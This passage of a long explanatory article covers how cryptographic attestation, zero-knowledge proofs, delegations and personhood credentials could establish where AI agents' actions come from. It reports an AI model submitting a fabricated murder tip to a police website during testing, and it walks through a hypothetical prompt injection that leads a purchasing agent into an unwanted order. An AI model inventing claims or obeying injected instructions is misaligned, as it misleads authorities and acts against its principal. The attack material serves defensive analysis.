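The newspaper's software translates both conditions into equations. If the crop starts *a* columns from the left and *b* rows from the top, every pixel has to satisfy *y*(*i*, *j*) = *x*(*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*), where *x* is the original and *y* is the published picture. If someone paints a crack into the bridge in the published picture, at least one equation fails for the original that the camera signed. The newspaper then cannot produce a valid proof without forging a signature or finding another picture with the same hash.

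Edits that change pixel values need equations that allow for rounding. One common way to convert a colour pixel to a grey value Y uses the amounts of red, green and blue:

299R + 587G + 114B = 1000Y + r, with 0 ≤ r < 1000.

For R = 100, G = 150 and B = 200, the left side is 140,750, so Y is 140 and the remainder r is 750. Without the limit on r, a forger could turn the pixel black by setting Y to 0 and r to 140,750, and the equation would still hold.

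The proof system combines all these equations into one proof that a reader's software can check without seeing x. The newspaper could crop out a bystander and still prove that the rest of the picture came from the camera. Sony's service also lets photographers share a report on an edited picture without revealing the original, but readers then have to trust Sony's analysis. With a zero-knowledge proof, they would instead have to trust the camera, the proof system and the list of permitted edits. Producing the proof can take a lot of computing power.

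Someone still has to decide what belongs on that list. Even cropping can mislead, for example by removing the film crew standing beside a staged disaster. The proof would show that the newspaper only cropped the picture, but readers couldn't see what it had cut. The proof would also carry over any mistake the camera had made. For example, a valid proof could show that a close-up of the pug pilot was an honest crop of the picture Horshack's Nikon signed.

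## What does hardware attestation prove about an agent's action?

A server can sign a description of the software it has loaded, much as a camera can sign a photo. Someone who receives a message from an AI agent can use that description to find out what software produced the message. This procedure, called remote attestation, usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which protects code and data even from the machine's operator.

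Suppose that Keller, the firm that needs valves, runs its purchasing agent in a TEE on a rented server. The TEE holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent orders 400 valves from a parts supplier. The supplier has never dealt with this agent and wants to know which software sent the order.

### How a server proves what it has loaded

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the procedure for AMD's server processors. Intel's version differs mostly in its details.

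1. The supplier sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before. The reply has to contain this number, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
2. The server provides a measurement of its code. A small security processor on the chip calculated this measurement while it was setting up the virtual machine.
3. The security processor puts the measurement, the challenge, the firmware versions and the chip's identifier into a report. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret in the chip.
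4. The supplier checks the signature against AMD's certificate for that chip, and follows the certificates to AMD's root key, which is the trust anchor.
5. The supplier compares the measurement with the value it expects for the agent's software. It also rejects the report if the firmware is out of date or if debugging is on.

The measurement is a chain of hashes. The security processor loads the virtual machine's memory one page at a time and updates a digest D after each page:

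D_i = H(D_(i−1), H(page i), address, type, permissions),

where H is the hash function SHA-384. Each digest includes the one before it, so the final value changes if anyone alters one byte or loads the same pages in a different order.

A valid report shows that such a machine exists, but the order could still have come from somewhere else. To link the order to the machine, the virtual machine creates a key pair and has the security processor include a hash of the public key in the report. The supplier then knows that messages signed with the matching private key come from the measured software, as long as the software keeps that key secret.

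A digest is a string of 96 hexadecimal characters that doesn't show what a program does. To make the comparison in the last step, the supplier has to get the expected value from the program's publisher, or build the program from its source code and calculate the value. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior" and point out that the report on a program with a backdoor is just as valid as any other. If a server had loaded the release of XZ that contained Jia Tan's backdoor, its measurement would have matched that of the published version. Anyone who publishes a list of good measurements is therefore vouching for the software.

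### Measuring the model

The launch measurement normally covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the startup files. It does not cover anything the machine loads later from a disk or a network, which usually includes an AI model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they largely determine how it behaves. The measured program can hash the weights itself and add the result to the report. The supplier then relies on that program to do this correctly, but can check which program it was.

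*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to most of a model's lifecycle. It provides property attestation, which is evidence that a model or dataset has a property the verifier cares about. Each piece of evidence links an operation to its inputs and outputs. It can show, for example, that a company trained one model on a certain dataset to produce another, that a model got a certain score on a test, or that it gave a certain answer in a chat.

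PAL*M runs the operation in a TEE on an Intel processor, together with an Nvidia graphics chip that supplies its own attestation. It hashes the inputs and outputs and has the Intel hardware sign the results. The verifier sees the hashes, so the company can keep its weights and data confidential. The verifier does not need to be present, because whoever requested the operation can save the evidence and pass it on later.

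Training data is often too large for the protected memory, so the program reads it from an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter records between readings. PAL*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and, because the records are read in random order, combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on order. A toy version would add them up. Records with hashes 12, 30 and 7 give 49 in any order, and a substituted record would almost always change the total. A real scheme uses numbers so large that nobody can feasibly find a different set of records with the same result.

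The verifier interprets the evidence using reference values from a trusted authority, which must decide what hashes count as having the property. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a security-protocol analyser to confirm that a dishonest company could not forge the evidence. This result holds only under their assumptions, including that the chips work correctly and nobody attacks them physically.

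If Keller's agent sends its prompts to a model on another company's servers, the supplier needs an attestation from those servers too. With both attestations, the supplier could learn which program sent which prompt to which model, and that the model replied with an order for 400 valves and a statement that Keller had none in stock. The hash of the prompt would show what the model received, but not that the stock figures in the prompt were right or that whoever wrote the instructions was honest.

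### Proving a calculation without a trusted chip

The zero-knowledge proofs that can show how a newspaper edited a photograph can also show how a model produced an answer. Running a trained model on an input is known as inference. The model's owner first publishes a hash of the weights w. For an input x and an output y, the owner then proves that it knows a w such that

- the hash of w is the published value, and
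- y = f(w, x), where f is the model's calculation.

Most of that calculation consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A verifier can check a product without repeating the whole multiplication. To test whether C = A·B, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

A·(B·r) = C·r.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 2), then B·r is (17, 23), and A·(B·r) is (63, 143). C·r is also (63, 143) if C is correct. If the owner changes the 50 to 51, C·r becomes (63, 145) and the check fails. An unlucky choice such as r = (1, 0) would miss the change, so real systems pick r from a very large range, and only after the owner has committed to C.

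Between multiplications, models apply other functions. A common one, y = max(0, x), replaces negative numbers with zero. This equation is true exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y·(y − x) = 0, and a proof can include these three conditions. If x is −3, the owner cannot claim that y is 5, because 5 × 8 is not zero.

The proof system combines all these checks into one proof. It usually calculates the random numbers by hashing the owner's commitments, so the owner cannot choose numbers that suit it and no verifier has to take part. The proof generally works with whole numbers, so the owner may have to round the weights, and the proven model can differ slightly from the original. Many models generate text partly at random. The proof has to fix those random choices too, or the owner could run the model repeatedly and prove only the answer it preferred.

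A zero-knowledge proof of the model's calculation has no chip secret for an attacker to steal, but it doesn't cover the program that wrote the prompt and sent the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues chose trusted hardware for PAL*M because they think zero-knowledge methods fall short of requirements including efficiency and scale.

### Did the principal agree?

Neither an attestation nor a proof of inference shows that Keller wanted the valves. The supplier needs evidence of that from Keller, the agent's principal. Keller can sign a delegation, which authorizes the holder of a certain key to act for the firm within certain limits. The agent signs the order with that key and attaches the delegation. The supplier checks both signatures, the expiry date, whether Keller has revoked the delegation, and whether the order is within the limits.

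If the valves cost £1.50 each, the order comes to £600. The supplier should refuse it if Keller has set a limit of £500 per order. However, the agent could place two £300 orders with different suppliers, and each order would be within the limit. A limit on total spending needs a shared record, such as an account that every payment goes through.

Keller can grant permission to the key that the virtual machine created. Unless that key leaks, only the measured software can use the permission, not a modified copy of the agent.

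Several standards cover parts of this process. OAuth, which many websites use to give apps limited access to an account, has had an extension called Token Exchange since 2020 that distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An agent that impersonates Keller gets a token that makes it look exactly like Keller. With delegation, the token names Keller as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the agent hands the job to another agent, the new token can list both agents, but services are supposed to base their decisions only on Keller and the current actor.

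Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to record what a buyer has approved. The buyer can sign a mandate for a particular shopping cart, or a broader one that lets the agent buy later within stated conditions. SPIFFE, an older standard, identifies programs rather than the people behind them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) discusses a version in which an organisation's server checks a machine's attestation and then issues it an identity document. Others accept the document without repeating the check, so they must trust the server.

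A signed delegation proves agreement to a range of actions, not to each action within it. Suppose the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions to order 300 valves for delivery to a different address. This is a prompt injection, an attack that disguises instructions as ordinary content. If the agent obeys, the £450 order comes from the right software, carries a valid delegation and is within the limit, but Keller never wanted it. Keller could require a member of staff to sign every order, as with a mandate for a particular cart. That would prevent many such orders but also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

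### A false tip from a genuine model

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the website gave no description of the killer. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

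Suppose the form had required every proof described so far. An attestation could have shown that Anthropic's test program was running with the genuine weights of Claude Haiku 4.5. A delegation could have named Anthropic as the principal, and a proof of inference could have shown that the model produced exactly those words. Even if all of these proofs had been valid, the tip would still have been false.

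They would still have helped the police. A program that only reads web pages cannot have seen anyone in the street, so proof of the sender's identity would have been strong evidence against the tip. The police would also have known whom to contact that day, rather than hearing from Anthropic more than 11 weeks later.

Whether the model had permission is less clear. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Those instructions, even if signed, might therefore have allowed the tip. A delegation that listed only permitted actions, such as reading pages, would have excluded it,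 but the police website or the software around the model would still have had to enforce the list.

### What the chip makers leave out

These proofs, apart from the zero-knowledge kind, also assume that the chip's secrets are safe. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design treats the operator's software as hostile but trusts whoever houses the machine not to attack its hardware. In a cloud data centre, the same company usually fills both roles, so a customer who doesn't trust its administrators' software must still trust its technicians not to tamper with the hardware of a running server.

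AMD's design also does not stop the operator from switching the machine off or protect against faults in the customer's own software. It reduces but does not eliminate leaks through timing and other side effects of computation. Its protections all depend on AMD's factories, firmware and root keys. Asad and colleagues, who work at the company Confidential.ai, describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

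Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed how much hardware attestation depends on who has physical access to the server. In both, the attacker fits a device between the server's memory modules and their sockets. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000 and notes that both Intel and AMD class them as out of scope. The processors encrypt everything they store in memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. TEE.fail exploits this by watching the traffic between the processor and memory, and Battering RAM by making different addresses lead to the same place in memory.

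The protection relied on the assumption that nobody with physical access would attack the machine, and that assumption failed. AMD's newer processors can hide the encrypted text from the operator's software, but TEE.fail avoids this by reading the text directly from the memory connection. Sakurai points out that a full repair needs new encryption hardware. Intel once sold processors whose encryption varied with every write, but it discontinued them, partly for performance reasons.

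On Intel's systems, the attacker can extract the key that signs attestation reports, because the machine keeps it in main memory. The attacker can then sign a report about software that never ran. A supplier that accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip will also accept a forged report signed with a key from someone's privately owned server. An outsider would still lack Keller's delegation, so the greater danger is that the agent's operator could claim to run the approved software while running something else.

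*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack extracted the root secret from which these chips derive their signing keys. It requires full control of the server and its firmware, which SEV-SNP is designed to withstand.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from faulty firmware by giving each version a different key. In simplified form, the chip hashes the root secret repeatedly and gives newer firmware the result of fewer rounds. Version 250 might get the result after 5 rounds and version 240 the result after 15. Hashing the newer value ten more times gives the older one, but nobody can reverse the hash to get the newer value from the older one. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore cannot sign as new firmware.

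This works only if firmware can never obtain the root secret. AMD had prevented software from reading the secret but had not properly protected it from being overwritten, and Shen and Qin found that this was enough to recover it. With it, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not yet written, so updating such a chip cannot restore trust in its reports.

AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier attack that exploits a flaw disclosed in 2021. That is accurate, but the separate keys were meant to keep reports trustworthy even when an attacker controls old firmware. The flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. Suppliers can protect themselves by rejecting all reports from Milan processors. They can recognise these reports because AMD uses a different intermediate key for each processor family.

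### Vouching for where a machine is kept

If physical access is the problem, a verifier needs to know who has that access. An ordinary attestation identifies the software and the chip but not the building they are in. Several recent schemes therefore have an organisation vouch for the machine.

| Scheme | Who vouches | What connects the voucher to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or someone who signs for the owner | Intel's identifier for the machine |
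| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider | A key in a separate security chip (TPM) or a software version of one |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Member organisations, by majority vote | The processor's identifier in a shared registry |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The processor's identifier in a certificate |

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, has the simplest check. Suppose a cloud provider buys a server whose processor has the identifier C41. The provider checks the chip maker's signature on that identifier. It then issues and publishes its own certificate for C41.

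When Keller's agent sends its report, the supplier first runs the usual attestation checks. It then takes the chip's identifier from the verified report or from the chip maker's certificate, and checks that the cloud provider signed the certificate for C41 and has not revoked it. If the two identifiers match, the supplier concludes that the agent is running on one of the provider's machines.

An attacker can copy the provider's certificate, because it is public. But if the attacker's own server has the identifier 7A3, its report will not match a certificate for C41. Stealing the signing key from that server does not help either, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to 7A3.

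Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly but cover only Intel's systems. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) warn in the July 2026 draft of *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. The signer doesn't have to be the owner. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If a provider sells a server after one year, the endorsement could remain valid for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods and a factory reset that gives the machine a new identifier when its owner changes. TEE Anchor's certificates can be revoked individually, but the provider has to remember to do it.

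Data Center Execution Assurance, the design in *Proof of Cloud*, also checks some of the software that the operator runs. The virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's key in its attestation report, and the verifier challenges both the processor and the TPM. If the two replies are inconsistent, they probably came from different machines. Sakurai objects that the TPM's security then becomes another concern.

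The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to PGP. According to Sakurai, members may visit a machine in person before they vote on whether to register it. Kernel developers similarly met in person to check one another's keys.

All of these schemes still require trust in the organisation. Sakurai's design assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, and it leaves the organisation responsible for its own security and its suppliers. A dishonest technician inside the data centre could attack C41, and the certificate would still match. It would also match after a software attack like the one on Milan, because a forged report based on C41's own secret carries the correct identifier. In that case, TEE Anchor would help only after the organisation noticed the attack and revoked the certificate.

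Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future business by attacking its own machines than it could gain. That is a good reason to trust a large provider with an order for valves, but a weaker one when the secret is extremely valuable or the attacker is an employee, who would not bear most of the provider's losses. *Mind the Gap*, from Flashbots, where several of the design's creators work, argues more modestly that every customer of a cloud TEE already trusts the data centre not to attack the hardware, and that an endorsement at least identifies the company they are trusting.

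The company's name is useful if the supplier can find out something about the company. But any organisation can issue TEE Anchor certificates, including a shell company that keeps its servers in a basement. A hardware proof with a certificate from an unknown company is no safer from physical attack than one without a certificate. The supplier therefore has to choose which organisations to accept, as a PGP user chooses introducers.

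## Can proof of being one distinct person replace vouching?

A supplier that accepted certificates from any organisation would be open to shell companies, just as a rating system that accepts any account is open to fake ones, because an attacker can easily get new identities. Personhood credentials are meant to limit each person to one identity per service, so that someone who wants 1,000 accounts needs 999 other people.

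Limiting each person to one credential would make many Sybil attacks harder. Cheng and Friedman's attack on symmetric scores, for example, makes a fake copy of every member of a network. If each copy had to be a different person, copying a 10,000-member network would take 10,000 people. The protection depends on whether the issuer can tell people apart and whether people keep their credentials to themselves.

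### One person, one pseudonym

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, August 2024) proposes credentials that meet two requirements. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential and try to prevent transfer and theft. The holder must be able to use a different pseudonym with each service, and nobody must be able to link these pseudonyms to one another or to the holder, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

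The two requirements seem to conflict, because a service has to recognise a returning person without learning who it is. The usual solution gives each holder a secret number, k. Suppose Nadia's phone generates k and sends the issuer a sealed version of it. The issuer checks that Nadia has no credential yet and signs the sealed version without seeing k. To join a service, her phone turns the service's name into a number g and calculates a pseudonym

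N = g^k mod p,

where p is a large prime number. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated N from a secret the issuer has signed. The proof doesn't reveal the secret or show which signature goes with it.

With the toy values p = 23 and k = 6, a service whose number is 2 gets 2^6 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. A service whose number is 3 gets 3^6 = 729, which leaves 16. If Nadia tries to open a second account with the first service, her phone can only produce 18 again, and the service refuses. Anyone could find k here by trying every possibility, but there is no known practical way to tell that the two pseudonyms share a secret when the numbers are of realistic size.

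Adler and colleagues based their case on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or to break state-of-the-art cryptography. The second limit looks less certain now that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, since many anonymous credentials depend on elliptic curves.

If Nadia loses her phone, an issuer that never saw k cannot restore it. She needs a new secret, which gives her a new pseudonym on every service, so a service that had banned her would not recognise her. The issuer could allow only one replacement a year, but every banned user would still get a fresh start each year, and some honest users would be locked out for months.

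The limit of one credential per person also applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single body controls who can take part online. If a service accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare their records, one person may be able to open five accounts.

### Irises, passports and meetings

World, which Sam Altman co-founded as Worldcoin, scans people's eyes with a device called the Orb. The Orb turns each iris pattern into a code, which the system compares with the codes of everyone already registered. By the end of 2025, World had verified fewer than 20 million people, against a goal of 1 billion.

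The comparison gets harder as the register grows. If two different people's codes match with probability f, and N people have registered, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

Suppose f is one in 10 billion. With 20 million people registered, the system would turn away 0.2% of honest newcomers, but with 1 billion it would turn away about 9.5%. Making the match stricter would reduce these errors but let more people register twice.

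Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, warned in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) that the manufacturer of a device like the Orb could build in a backdoor and create any number of fake people. A service that accepts World's credentials therefore has to trust the Orb's manufacturer, just as a supplier that accepts a chip maker's attestations has to trust the chip maker. Regulators in several countries have restricted World's collection of biometric data.

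Government documents reach far more people. India's Aadhaar system covers more than a billion, and most countries issue passports with a chip that carries the holder's details and the state's signature. A phone can read the chip and produce a zero-knowledge proof that its owner has a valid passport. However, passports are not designed to be limited to one per person. A dual national can have two, and a renewed passport normally has a new number. If the pseudonym depends only on data in the passport, the issuing state can also calculate it and link it to the holder, which violates the requirement that nobody can do so. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official identification.

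Criminals also steal documents. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman who had helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans.

Three smaller systems were designed to work without biometric hardware or governments. Each had thousands or tens of thousands of members in the early 2020s.

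- Proof of Humanity asked newcomers for a video, a deposit and a voucher from an existing member. Anyone could then challenge the entry, and paid jurors settled the dispute.
- BrightID built a network of people who confirmed that they knew one another, and also held video meetings at which newcomers could get a basic verification.
- Idena had all its members take a short test at the same moment, so that nobody could take it twice. Newcomers needed an invitation.

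Proof of Humanity could remove members who had vouched for a fake, which gave members a reason to vouch carefully. But newcomers who knew no member could ask strangers in a chat group to vouch for them, and those strangers had only the newcomer's video as evidence. Detecting a duplicate also required somebody to notice the same face among thousands. Realistic AI video weakens both checks.

BrightID's network had the same problems as other social graphs. Honest people with few connections looked like fake accounts, and well-connected members could help fake accounts look honest. A host who meets hundreds of people on video calls will not reliably remember who has attended before.

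Idena came closest to meeting Douceur's condition that all tests happen at the same time. Its test showed four pictures in two orders and asked which order told a sensible story. Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer tried these puzzles on AI models in *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (2025). People chose correctly 95.3% of the time, the best single model 77.9%, and a combination of 15 models 85.2%. Models have improved so much since then that the test probably no longer excludes them.

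Idena had a more serious weakness even when only people could pass its test. In *Compressed to 0* (2024), Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found that "puppeteers" had come to control a large share of its accounts by paying real people to take the test. Testing everyone simultaneously limited each person to one account, but it did not ensure that the person controlled that account.

### Linux ID

The largest current attempt to combine vouching with personhood credentials is Linux ID, the version of the First Person Project for Linux kernel developers. LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's group for such projects, traces it to October 2024, when the foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, asked members for a way to show that developers are real people with real relationships without using a central identity database.

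LF Decentralized Trust criticizes the Linux kernel's current keyring because everyone can see who has signed whose key and because administrators do much of the work by hand. Linux ID replaces PGP signatures with several kinds of signed credentials. Suppose a new developer, Tess, wants to join the kernel community, and Omar is already a member.

1. Tess gets a credential showing that she is a real person. Affinidi's *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?*, from the company that wrote much of the software, suggests that the issuer could be her employer, a government authority or the Linux Foundation.
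2. Tess's and Omar's software each create an identifier that they use only with each other. They then exchange relationship credentials, which are signed statements that contain both identifiers.
3. The kernel community, which has an identifier of its own, gives Tess a membership credential.
4. Tess can show that membership to another project that accepts the kernel community's credentials.

The identifiers follow a web standard for decentralized identifiers, or DIDs. Each one leads to a document that lists its owner's current keys, so Tess can replace a key without asking Omar to vouch for her again. This is an advantage over PGP, where people who change keys have to collect new signatures. Affinidi also emphasises that relationship credentials can expire and the signer can revoke them, but PGP has long allowed both for signatures on keys.

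The *CCG Atlantic Weekly* minutes of January 20, 2026, from a discussion group at the web standards body W3C, list further identifiers for memberships and for "personas", which help people control how much of their activity others can link. The minutes also mention endorsement credentials and a plan to apply the same principles to AI agents that act for people.

A relationship credential does not show that Tess is unique, because she could create a second set of identifiers and ask someone else to sign them. The membership credential is meant to show uniqueness, and LF Decentralized Trust counts it as a personhood credential only if the community issues one per person. Each community decides how to check this. If the kernel community relies on members who know Tess, it is relying on vouching again. If it relies on employers, Tess could get one credential from her current employer and another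 from her previous one, unless the two compare records.

Communities can also be fake. LF Decentralized Trust expects the model to grow to millions of communities, as the web grew to millions of websites. An attacker could start one, issue 1,000 memberships to invented people, and present those memberships to other projects. Communities can form networks with common rules and a registry of members. The First Person Cooperative, founded in October 2025, plans to run a worldwide network of this kind. Whoever decides which communities to admit becomes a trust anchor for everyone who relies on the registry.

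Privacy makes it harder to detect such attacks. Anyone can trace a path from a kernel developer's PGP key to Torvalds, but Linux ID hides the links unless their owners disclose them. Defences such as maximum flow depend on knowing who is linked to whom. Zero-knowledge proofs could show, for example, that three different members have vouched for Tess without naming those members. Hart Montgomery of the Linux Foundation and a team led by the Berkeley cryptographer Sanjam Garg have been developing such proofs. A project would have to decide in advance which facts members must prove, because outsiders could no longer search the network for suspicious patterns.

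### From Napa to Prague

The project had its first large public trial on February 23, 2026, at a one-day event for about 200 people in Napa, California. Two of its promoters describe the results differently. LF Decentralized Trust counts more than 650 new connections between people, more than 250 between people and AI agents, and more than 30,000 encrypted messages. Affinidi counts 251 "peer-to-peer connections" and 148 relationship credentials. Affinidi's 251 is close to LF Decentralized Trust's figure for connections between people and agents, so one of the two organizations may have mislabelled the number.

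Even the higher figures show only that people could use the app. Affinidi points out that participants had no training, which is encouraging because PGP has always been hard to use. Neither account mentions anyone trying to register twice or collect credentials under a false name.

Two days later, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, Affinidi's chief executive, Glenn Gore, and Daniela Barbosa of the Linux Foundation presented the project. The programme, LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026), said the new credentials were "being implemented to replace" the kernel's web of trust. Affinidi later described Linux ID more cautiously, as "still being explored". Gore told the audience that Linux ID would not eliminate supply-chain attacks: "it just raises the cost."

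The Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard reports that kernel maintainers at a later workshop engaged with the approach and saw promise in it. The lab's staff helped draft the specification for relationship credentials, so this is also an insider's account.

Independent comments are few and less enthusiastic. Thorsten Leemhuis, who tracks kernel regressions, shared the plan on the kernel community's social network. One reply asked whether it was just PGP's web of trust again, "a 30 year old thing". Another participant watched the recording of the February presentation and was surprised to find a rudimentary discussion, but could not follow it because the audience had no microphone and the speakers did not repeat the questions. That discussion might have been the best evidence of what outsiders thought.

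LF Decentralized Trust hoped to have a version ready for kernel maintainers to review at their summit in Prague on October 8, 2026. Reed and colleagues were due to speak at the Linux Plumbers Conference there the day before. In their abstract, they promised a "fully functional, large implementation" and said that the demonstration would show it was ready for kernel.org to adopt. Open Source Summit Europe (2026) also listed a talk on proofs of personhood by Montgomery and Reed for October 9. These announcements were made before the meetings, so they show only what the speakers intended to argue. Neither the Linux Foundation nor kernel.org appears to have announced a decision since, and *Kernel developer PGP keyring* still tells newcomers to get a PGP signature.

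The XZ attack, which all the promoters cite as a reason for the change, is an awkward example because XZ was outside the kernel project and Jia Tan gained access through useful work, without breaking PGP. A personhood requirement would have made the supporting accounts, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, harder to create, since each would have needed a real person behind it. But the Tan persona would have needed only one credential, and if a state was responsible, as LF Decentralized Trust thinks likely, its own officials could have issued a genuine document in a false name.

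### Renting a person

Reed and colleagues also hope to address the "North Korean developer" problem, in which IT workers hide their nationality to get jobs. Some of these workers use identities that other people willingly lend them. In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced that three American men had pleaded guilty after letting overseas workers use their identities to get jobs and keeping the employers' laptops in their homes. All three would have qualified for a personhood credential, and two had taken drug tests on the workers' behalf. One, a soldier on active duty at the time, earned at least $51,000, while the other two earned less than $5,000 each.

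A Sybil attack would cost as much as renting the credentials it needs. If people rent theirs out for $20 each, 1,000 would cost $20,000. That would be enough to protect many systems where fakes are now almost free. The false ratings of AI agents that Xiong and colleagues studied cost a few cents each at most. If every rating needed a separate rented credential, each would cost $20, far more than the typical paid agent on Base had earned, so the attack would rarely be worthwhile. But $20,000 would be a small expense for somebody trying to put a backdoor in software that runs on millions of servers.

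The $20 figure is an illustration, but a market for these credentials does exist. In May 2023, CoinDesk reported that people in China were buying World credentials for around $30, often from people who had registered in poorer countries. In September 2024, Singapore's government told parliament that police were investigating seven people over the suspected trade in Worldcoin accounts.

Several measures make an outright sale harder. World can compare the user's face with a picture taken at registration, and a buyer's face won't match. An issuer can also let people cancel an old credential by registering again in person, so a buyer risks paying for a credential that the seller then cancels. In 2001, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed tying all of a person's credentials to one secret, so that anyone who shares one credential shares them all.

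None of these prevents a rental in which the owner keeps the phone, passes the face check and presses the button on request. The owner may lose little by doing so, because nobody can link the rented pseudonym to the owner's accounts elsewhere. If a service bans the pseudonym, those accounts are unaffected, and the owner can rent out the same credential to different customers at many services. The rule that protects people's privacy therefore also lowers the price at which some will rent out their identities.

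Coerced people may not be paid at all. A romance-baiting gang that holds 300 trafficked workers captive could have 300 genuine credentials, each of which would pass a test of whether its owner was real, unique and present.

Even a personhood credential that stays with its owner doesn't show that the owner is honest or skilled. If Omar has one, Nadia knows that he is a distinct person, but she still has to judge whether he checks keys carefully. The credential can replace the part of a voucher that shows somebody exists, but not the endorsement. It can also prevent one person from giving the same endorsement 1,000 times.

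### Counting principals instead of agents

An honest person may run many AI agents, so requiring a human behind each account would not limit the number of agents. Adler and colleagues suggested that people could use their credentials to show that an agent acts for a real person. A rating service can also count all of a principal's agents together.

To do this, the service requires each agent to present a signed delegation from its principal, along with the principal's pseudonym for that service and a proof that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential. Mallory can start another 1,000 agents, but they will all carry the same pseudonym. The service averages the ratings within each pseudonym first, and then averages the results:

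score = (1 / P) · Σ r_i,

where P is the number of principals and r_i is the average rating from principal i's agents.

Suppose Mallory's 997 agents all give a translation service 100 points, while three other people's agents give it 40 each. The average over agents is (997 × 100 + 3 × 40) / 1,000 = 99.8. The average over principals is (100 + 3 × 40) / 4 = 55. If Mallory rents another 50 credentials for $1,000 and uses them to give 100 points each, the average over principals rises to (51 × 100 + 3 × 40) / 54 = 96.7. Counting by principal prevents Mallory from raising the score by running more agents, but Mallory can still raise it by paying people for their credentials.

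The method works only if the service ignores agents that don't name a principal. This is easy for one marketplace to enforce and much harder across the internet. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems under one organisation, systems with agreed rules between organisations, and open environments with no central authority. Any one organisation has fewer controls available in each successive setting. The study lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that these controls depend on.

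Many agents act for companies, which raises a further difficulty. If Keller counts as one principal, so does a shell company registered online for a small fee. If the service instead counts the people behind a company, it has to decide whether Keller's vote belongs to its director, its owners or the employee who set up the agent. A director of 20 companies might then have one vote or 20. Personhood credentials cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what the rating is supposed to measure.

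Agents acting for different principals can also share the same biases. Suppose 1,000 people who have never met each ask an assistant to choose and rate a translation service, and all the assistants use the same AI model. If that model is biased towards one provider, the provider gets 1,000 favourable ratings on behalf of 1,000 real people, without rented credentials or deception. The ratings are no more independent than the signatures of Petra, Quinn and Rosa when all three had copied Uma's key from the same web page. The service collecting the ratings could give less weight to those produced by the same model, but each agent would have to prove which model it used.

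## What do vouchers and proofs reveal about the people who use them?

Most vouchers and proofs reveal something about the people who use them, because they work by linking a picture, key or order to something a stranger can check. These links may show who someone's friends are, where they took a photograph or what they are buying. Similarly, a rating service that makes agents prove which model they used also learns something about whoever each agent acts for. Designers can hide many of these links, but they usually lose some ability to trace and revoke a bad key.

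### Who knows whom

A PGP signature on someone's key helps strangers only if it is public. It identifies the signer's key and includes a date, so anyone who downloads the kernel keyring can see which developers signed one another's keys and when. If 20 of them did so in the same week, they probably met at a conference. Revealing this is harmless for most kernel developers, but a list of an activist's contacts could be more dangerous than anything the activist publishes. GnuPG can also make local signatures, which reveal nothing because they stay on the user's own computer, but for the same reason they don't help anyone else.

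Sybil defences need the same information, because they rely on there being few links between honest people and fake identities. Participants in SybilLimit, for example, reveal the last link of each of their random walks.

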